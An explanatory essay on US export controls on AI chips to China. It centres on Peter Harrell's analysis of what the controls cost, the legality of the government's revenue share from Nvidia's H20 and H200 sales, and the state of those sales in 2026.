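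The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule on foreign data centres, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another agency write a BIS rule. Harrell had asked for sanctions and export controls to work together more closely, but he presumably didn't mean that the Treasury should write export control rules.

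### What do the controls cost?

Harrell told the Commission that compliance takes money a company could otherwise spend on research or investment. A company that loses a foreign market may also decide not to build the American factory that would have supplied it. If the US acts alone too often, foreign firms will have a reason to design American parts out of their products. That would hurt American companies and weaken later controls, which work only if foreigners need American technology.

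Harrell gave two reasons not to exaggerate these costs. First, doing nothing can also be expensive. He cited estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy trillions of dollars. Second, markets adjust. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that about 29 per cent of the world's chip sales take place in China, but many of those chips go into products that China assembles and then exports. Harrell expects China's share to fall as companies move assembly elsewhere. He told ChinaTalk that many of the sales American companies lose in China will probably move to other markets rather than to Chinese competitors.

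This seems right for a chip in a phone that a factory in China assembles for sale in Europe. If the factory moves to Vietnam, the chipmaker can sell to it there. It is less convincing for AI chips that Chinese companies want for their own data centres, because that demand stays in China.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is among those who argue that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards making its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Rhodium Group estimates that, with strict enforcement, the United States would have 17 times as much AI computing power in 2030 as Chinese companies can use if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows quickly. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud providers, those multiples would fall to 5 and 3.

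So strict enforcement looks better whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly, as long as the controls don't affect that growth. If Huang is right and strict enforcement causes the fast growth, the figure for 2030 is 5 with or without it, and the advantage that year disappears. The US would still have had a larger lead until then, which matters a lot to people who think the next few years of AI development will be decisive.

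Charles Wessner of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, objects more broadly in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He says they need to be paired with sustained investment in innovation. Harrell would probably agree. He ended his statement by saying that controls matter less than innovation at home, since they can't stop China from getting a technology it invents first.

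Harrell also wanted Congress to create a unit at BIS, like the chief economist's office that OFAC set up in 2023, to study the economic effects of export controls. It could investigate, for example, whether lost sales go to Chinese competitors.

### Would the threat of sanctions protect Taiwan?

Harrell doubts that the US can count on threats of sanctions and export controls as a last resort to deter China from war, though he thinks they can change China's behaviour in other matters. Such threats did not stop Putin from invading Ukraine, and Harrell fears that Xi Jinping might also accept the penalties for something Xi considers essential. The failure with Russia is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that threats would fail with China, which trades far more with the countries that would impose the sanctions.

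Harrell thinks Beijing is deterred most by the fear of losing a war, or of getting stuck in a long one as Russia did. Export controls can add to that fear by slowing China's military development well before any crisis. He can therefore doubt that the threat of sanctions would deter China and still cite the cost of a war as a reason for export controls.

The argument depends on how much the controls reduce the chance of war. One estimate Harrell cited, from Bloomberg, put the cost of a war over Taiwan at $10 trillion. If the controls lowered the probability by one percentage point, that would be worth $100 billion, enough to justify large losses for American companies. Harrell didn't estimate the change in probability, and probably no one could with much confidence.

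## What does he object to in the chip sales approved since 2025?

Harrell objects mainly to the US government taking a share of the revenue. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 AI chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. Harrell said the payment was probably illegal, did nothing for national security, and would tempt officials to approve sales they should refuse. He was much less critical of the sales themselves. He made these comments four months before President Trump agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200.

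### The H20 and the 15 per cent deal

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within the October 2023 chip rules, which limited computing speed but not memory bandwidth, or how fast a chip can read and write its memory. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded that August, RAND researcher Lennart Heim said the H20 was about seven times slower than Nvidia's H100 at calculation but had faster memory, at four terabytes per second. Huawei's Ascend 910C had a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second.

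The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training AI models but a good one for running them. A model has to read many stored values for each word it generates, so memory often limits its speed. Reasoning models made memory more important because they work through many intermediate steps before they answer. They can also generate text that developers use to train the next model, so a chip that runs models well helps with training too.

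Nvidia was selling the H20 legally in China when Harrell praised the chip controls to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in May 2024. The Biden administration debated a ban but left office without imposing one. The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 by telling Nvidia it needed a licence. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and the 15 per cent deal followed in August. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. The chipmaker AMD accepted the same rate.

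### Harrell's objections

Harrell explained his view to Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues in *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast on AI law and policy. He first cautioned that nobody outside the deal knew its terms, including whether the payment was a condition of the licence. If it was, he knew of no precedent. The closest he could find was the State Department's registration fee for arms exporters, about $4,000 a year, which helps pay for the staff who handle the paperwork.

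He also saw no security purpose in the payment. If a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, it is just as dangerous after Nvidia has paid the Treasury. A government worried about the H20 could have made Nvidia weaken it further or restricted who could use it. Harrell guessed that Trump had already decided the chip was safe to sell and then saw a chance to raise money.

His third objection was that the deal gives agencies "perverse budgetary incentives" to issue licences that harm national security, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute similarly told Fortune (2025) that risking security for tax revenue was effectively the same as cutting the defence budget.

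The incentive may be weaker than Harrell suggests. ChinaTalk's host mentioned a projection of $15 billion a year in H20 sales, which would bring the government $2.25 billion. Harrell himself said the sums were not huge for the federal government, and the money wasn't going to the officials who review licences. Pressure from their superiors seems more likely to influence them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. That fits Harrell's worry, but Kessler could as easily have been responding to trade talks with China or to Nvidia's lobbying.

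### Is the payment legal?

Harrell pointed to two legal problems. The first arises under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4815(c), as Dong quotes it in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026), provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export licence. Harrell found it very hard to see how a payment demanded in return for a licence could comply.

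The second is the Constitution. Article I, section 9 says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The government may still charge exporters for services, so a court has to decide whether a given charge is a fee or a tax. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court considered a harbour "user fee" that Congress had set as a percentage of the cargo's value. The Court held that the charge could not apply to exports because it "bears the indicia of a tax", a phrase that the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* quotes in its account of the Nvidia deal. A cargo's value is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. Courts therefore look at whether a charge depends on the quantity or value of the goods, and how closely it matches the service the exporter receives.

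Suppose Nvidia sells $1 billion of H20s under one licence and owes the government $150 million. If ten officials spent a whole year on the application, at a cost of $200,000 each, the review would cost $2 million, and Nvidia would be paying 75 times that. The payment looks much more like a tax than a fee, because it would double if Nvidia sold twice as many chips under the same licence, while the review would cost about the same.

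Harrell said the government's best defence was that the H20 is a Taiwanese product. The chips could go straight from Taiwan to China, so arguably nobody exports them "from any State". Nvidia sends its designs out of the United States, but a design may not count as an "article". Harrell still thought a challenger would probably win. Vox's Future Perfect newsletter reported that he saw the deal as a clearly unconstitutional export tax, a stronger view than he gave on the podcast. Dong notes that some court decisions support the government's narrower reading and that the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

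Somebody would also have to sue, and Nvidia had little reason to, since the alternative to keeping 85 per cent of its Chinese revenue was getting none. Harrell doubted that anyone else could bring a case unless they had applied for a similar licence and been told to pay. He expected lawsuits if the government began charging exporters more widely.

Dong, a lawyer at the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, thinks many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American customers whose orders are delayed and states that lose corporate tax. Most would argue that the licences hurt them and that Trump would not have granted the licences without the payment. Trump's own account of the bargain supports this. But if Harrell is right that Trump had already decided the H20 was safe to sell, a court could strike down the payment and leave the sales in place,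 which wouldn't help a rival chipmaker. The states' claim is simpler because they object to the payment itself.

### The case for selling

Trump called the H20 obsolete and said Huawei already had something similar. Others in the administration share Nvidia's view that sales keep China dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. In January 2026 Nvidia said critics of the H200 sales were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026). ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) adds that the revenue helps American companies pay for research on their next chips.

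Heim's reply was mostly about quantity. The administration put Huawei's output at about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If Nvidia sold China a million H20s, as some projected, it would get five times as many chips from Nvidia as Huawei could make. Critics also say that China is already spending as much as it can on its own chip industry and that Nvidia's sales there won't make it stop. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security proposed renting computing power to Chinese companies instead, since the US could cut off access later. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres restricts much of such rentals.

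Harrell didn't really take a side. On the podcast he left questions about AI to the other guests. According to TBPN Digest's *Former Biden White House official Peter Harrell* (2025), an automated summary of another interview that August, he considered Huang's argument coherent but thought the levy worked against it, because raising the price of American chips makes little sense if the aim is to keep China buying them. ITIF made the same complaint about the later 25 per cent charge.

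This holds only if Nvidia passes the cost on to Chinese buyers. Harrell told Rozenshtein that the H20 cost so little to make that Nvidia could absorb the 15 per cent and still earn a high margin. Chinese buyers would then pay no more than before, but Nvidia would have less to spend on research.

### The H200

The H200 is a much better chip than the H20. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that it has almost six times the H20's performance, according to TechInformed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put it about 30 per cent ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Both comparisons can be right because Huawei's chip also calculates much faster than the H20. Carnegie also observed that Trump seemed to have won nothing from China in return for allowing the sales. It is harder to call the H200 obsolete, though Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are better still.

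The government's share rose to 25 per cent, and the administration changed how it would collect the money. H200s bound for China must first travel from Taiwan to the United States for a laboratory test that BIS requires, and they incur a 25 per cent duty on arrival. Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026, the day after BIS announced its new licensing policy. His proclamation exempts nearly all chips that will stay in the country, so in practice the duty falls on chips going to China.

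On paper, this is a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, and it is separate from the licence application. Dong argues that the separation is only formal. Routing the chips through the US also weakens the government's earlier defence, because they now leave for China from an American state.

Another of Dong's objections seems stronger. Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. But these chips enter the United States only because the government requires it, and they leave after testing, so it is hard to see how importing them threatens national security.

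Harrell said in 2025 that he would watch whether the government began charging for exports more broadly. By January, the government had extended the charge to a better chip at a higher rate, with similar arrangements for AMD and Intel, but not to other kinds of goods. The new policy also requires checks on buyers, which is closer to the kind of security measure he thought made sense.

However, his warning to the Commission about unseen transfers between Chinese companies gives a reason to doubt those checks, since licensing an approved buyer is only useful if the chip stays with that buyer. It is unclear whether Harrell would apply that argument to the H200. ITIF's biography of him lists its 17 November 2026 conference among his recent events, but doesn't report what he said there.

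### Where the sales stand

So far, Beijing has done more than Washington to limit H200 sales. The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first limited deliveries in August. Most of the chips each company could buy under its US licence still had to stay outside the mainland, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

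Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A 25 per cent duty on that amount would be $600 million, if customs valued the chips at their sale price. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress gave no reason. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

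This weakens the argument that sales will keep China dependent, because the Chinese government is deliberately limiting how much Chinese companies rely on the chips, even though the companies want them. Those limits also mean that the H200 decision has so far given China much less computing power than critics feared.

Huang, who resigned in November and returned 11 days later, still wants to sell chips to China. In a statement to lawmakers on 1 December, he accepted that national security requires some limits but again argued against a complete ban, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Two days later, at the Senate Banking Committee, the Republican chairman, Senator Tim Scott, gave a speech mainly about smuggling and remote access, in which he said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth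 Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, went further. She accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).
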